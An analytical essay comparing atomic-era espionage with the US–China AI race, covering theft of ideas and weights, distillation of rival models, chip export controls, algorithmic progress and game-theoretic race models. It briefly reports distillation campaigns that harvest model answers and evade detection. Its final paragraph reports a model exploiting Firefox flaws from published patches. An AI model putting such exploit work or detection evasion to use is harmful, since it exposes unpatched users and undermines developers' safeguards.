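The atomic spies were most useful for knowledge that could be written down, above all the design of the plutonium bomb. Likewise, theft should matter most in AI if a company's lead rests on a few ideas that a rival could use immediately. It should matter less if the lead rests on scale, since a spy can't steal a data centre. Engineering details fall in between, because they are harder to pass on than a single idea, but the Soviet spies still passed on about 10,000 pages. Researchers' sense of which experiments are worth running is even harder to steal, and a rival would probably do better to hire the researchers.

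Stolen ideas can also weaken controls on materials. American control of the richest uranium ore had made a uranium bomb slower and more expensive for the Soviet Union to build, and the stolen plutonium design helped Soviet scientists get round that control. In AI, a stolen method for training models with less computing power would similarly help a country that could not buy enough chips.

In a 2022 study that Hatz summarises, Toby Ord argues against leaving safety research until a project is close to building powerful AI. He expects the key ideas to leak, which would keep rivals close behind and leave the leader hardly any time to work on safety and control.

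The atomic history supports only part of this. The plutonium bomb design leaked, but the Soviet Union still needed four years to finish a bomb, largely because it had to build the production plants. A four-year lead in AI would allow a lot of time for safety research. The much shorter gaps between AI developers today better support Ord's conclusion.

Since Ord wrote, at least one leading company has acted as if it had ideas worth stealing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that publishing it risked giving others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's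 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive, so the redactions don't prove that it would have helped rivals much.

Some of the most valuable knowledge may be about data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs and training methods. Their largest runs used less than a millionth of the compute of a leading model, so the balance may differ at full scale. Followers can sometimes get good data without spying. ChinaTalk reports that leading companies buy datasets and practice tasks at a premium, and that suppliers often sell the same ones to other customers a few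 months later for far less.

A thief who copied a model's weights would get the result of the ideas, data and computing at once. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to protect its weights better. That is about half of Kimi's current lag, so good security can use up a fair part of a lead.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has no close nuclear equivalent, because the Manhattan Project did not sell access to its work. AI companies sell access to their models, so rivals can collect answers by asking questions. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had conducted about 16 million exchanges with its models for this purpose, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. Alibaba's campaign in September involved 151 million exchanges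 and targeted software engineering.

Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that several people in Washington said stricter measures against distillation, combined with tighter export controls, would put the United States further ahead. How much the measures against distillation could achieve depends on how much of China's progress comes from it.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese AI companies catch up. According to ChinaTalk, the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, and the institute calculated from how abilities have grown with compute in the past that this should put them about 13 months ahead. It then estimated that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. If this is right, distillation cuts the lead by about half, but Chinese companies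 would be only about a year behind without it. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, including experiments that DeepSeek published with its R1 model, and ChinaTalk notes that other estimates vary a good deal.

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider saves energy by staying close behind another. Chinese developers also learn from published research, hire the same data suppliers and avoid approaches that have already failed elsewhere, so part of a follower's speed comes from the leader. If American companies kept each new model private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from, and the real gap might not shrink.

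American companies are now making distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic thinks these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. The protection is weakest for programming, because customers can still see the code a model writes and the steps it takes. They can check whether the code works by running it, then train on the code that does. If the institute's estimate is right and the new defences hold, the gap should widen over the next few generations of models.

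### Whether denying chips preserves a lead

Chip controls would be most effective if a rival could catch up only through enormous training runs, but *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reason to doubt that a rival would need them. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent gain in what models can do has come from better algorithms, not just more compute (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

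A training run of 3 × 10²⁵ operations would take 10,000 H100 chips about 117 days. Many companies that could never match the leaders' total spending could afford that. IT之家 reports that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for regulating a large developer's models, a tenth of the level it once supported.

How long a shortage of chips holds a follower back depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose the leader trains with k times as much compute as the follower, and the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year. The follower can match the leader's present model after

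t = ln k / ln r

years. Researchers disagree widely about r. An older estimate, from models released between 2012 and 2023, is about three. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about six. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. The table shows the delay if the leader has 16 times the follower's compute, and if tighter controls double that advantage.

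| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Delay if the leader has 16 times as much | Delay if the leader has 32 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 30 months | 38 months |
| 6-fold | 19 months | 23 months |
| 16-fold | 12 months | 15 months |
| 60-fold | 8 months | 10 months |

Doubling the leader's compute advantage adds only two to eight months to its lead, so each further tightening of the controls gains less time than it might seem. Even at two months per doubling, a sixteenfold advantage implies a longer delay than the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average. Copying probably explains part of the difference. The leaders' advantage may also be smaller in any single training run than in total compute.

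MIRI's higher figures are doubtful. A reply to MIRI's article on LessWrong objects that the figures depend mostly on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Such models are easy to match with far less compute. The reply concedes that followers do make these savings in practice, but the savings are weak evidence of how fast the best methods are improving.

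Running models is also getting cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, find that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. This is the price of using a model, not of training one, and part of the fall may reflect lower profit margins. But if it came entirely from efficiency, a data centre that could answer 1,000 hard questions a day could answer 13,000 a day with the same chips a year later. A country that cannot buy new chips can therefore do more each year with the ones it has. Tabarrok (2026) points out in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the leaders benefit too, because their newest models also reach any given level more cheaply than older ones did.

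### Why followers still need compute

Better algorithms do not make chips unimportant, because developers need chips to find the algorithms. McCandlish himself stressed that compute remains an important foundation for AI research and development. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the speed of progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

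With equal labour and one-sixteenth of the compute, a follower would make discoveries about 29 per cent as fast as the leader. The true figure may be lower, because AI models now do some of the research and need chips to run. The estimate relies on exponents that one researcher assumed, but whatever their values, a company that can test few ideas has to choose them well or borrow ideas that others have tested.

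Borrowed ideas may also work less well at small scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a lot in large ones. In his invented example, a method multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by 4 in a run 100,000 times larger. A follower that steals such a method but lacks the chips for large runs gains very little. The table above is too optimistic about followers to the extent that recent progress has come from such methods.

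About 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Chip controls therefore probably help preserve the American lead, mainly by limiting how many experiments Chinese companies can run and how many customers they can serve. They are much less likely to stop those companies from training a good model a few months late.

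### Whether a narrow lead is more dangerous

Many people want a longer lead because they think it would give the leader time to be careful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman made a simple model of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

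The result depends on how much the teams dislike one another. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it can expect s(1 − e). To overtake the leader it must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its expected value is then about s − Δ. It accepts defeat only if

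s ≤ Δ / e

so this is as careful as the leader can afford to be. With complete enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With a lead of 0.6, the chance falls to 40 per cent. Halving the enmity while keeping the lead at 0.2 lowers it from 80 to 60 per cent.

In this model, the danger is greater when the lead is narrow and when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Espionage adds to the danger by narrowing the lead, revealing each side's strength and creating hostility. The finding about information is also a problem for treaties, because each side learns from monitoring how far the other has got.

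Stafford, Trager and Dafoe built a more complex model, in which a close race can sometimes be safer than a lopsided one. A country far behind a bitter enemy may think that its only hope is to take extreme risks. Suppose it considers the enemy's victory as bad as a disaster. To use invented numbers, it has a 2 per cent chance of winning if it works carefully. If it works recklessly, it has a 30 per cent chance, but three times in ten its AI then causes a disaster, so its chance of a safe victory is 21 per cent. That is still better than 2 per cent, so it will be reckless. If the two countries were level, careful work might give it a 50 per cent chance of winning and reckless work 65 per cent. With the same risk of disaster, reckless work would give it about a 46 per cent chance of a safe victory, so it would do better to be careful.

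Hatz, however, draws the lesson from the same model that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Both descriptions can be right if the danger of a close race depends on how hostile the rivals are. The main difference from *Racing to the Precipice* is probably luck. When everybody knows who is ahead and the most capable careless team is sure to win, a team that is far enough behind gains nothing by taking risks, whereas in a real research race it might get lucky and win.

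The United States cannot work out from either model how long a lead it needs. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, and that they should keep the lead as large as possible. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. If China's leaders regard an American victory as a catastrophe, a longer lead could give American companies more time but make those leaders less careful.

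### Catching up with a moving leader

Followers in both fields have copied what they could, but they have had to obtain materials and equipment themselves. The Soviet Union copied a bomb design but had to find uranium and build reactors. Chinese AI companies copy methods and train their models on American models' answers, but they have to buy, rent or make chips. AI followers have caught up faster largely because the equipment was easier to get. Many companies already owned thousands of suitable chips or could rent them, whereas the Soviet Union had no plutonium plant before its bomb programme.

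Other users can catch up even faster. When the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro were released in November, any organisation with enough chips to run the model immediately gained the same abilities without doing any research. Nuclear suppliers sometimes gave a recipient a design or a plant, but none made a working bomb available to everyone.

A state with one reliable nuclear weapon has most of what it wanted, even if its rival has thousands, but an AI developer that matches its rival's old model is still behind. The newsletter Interconnects describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. Measuring a lead in months can also be misleading when progress speeds up. METR found that Anthropic was developing its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a three-month lead represents as much progress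 as a six-month lead did before.

For some purposes, though, a follower does not need to match the leader. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which was 6 to 7 months behind the leading models in cybersecurity, could attack six versions of the Firefox browser by using published patches to identify the flaws they fixed. Each attack cost about $1,000. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and those who had not yet installed the patches were exposed.
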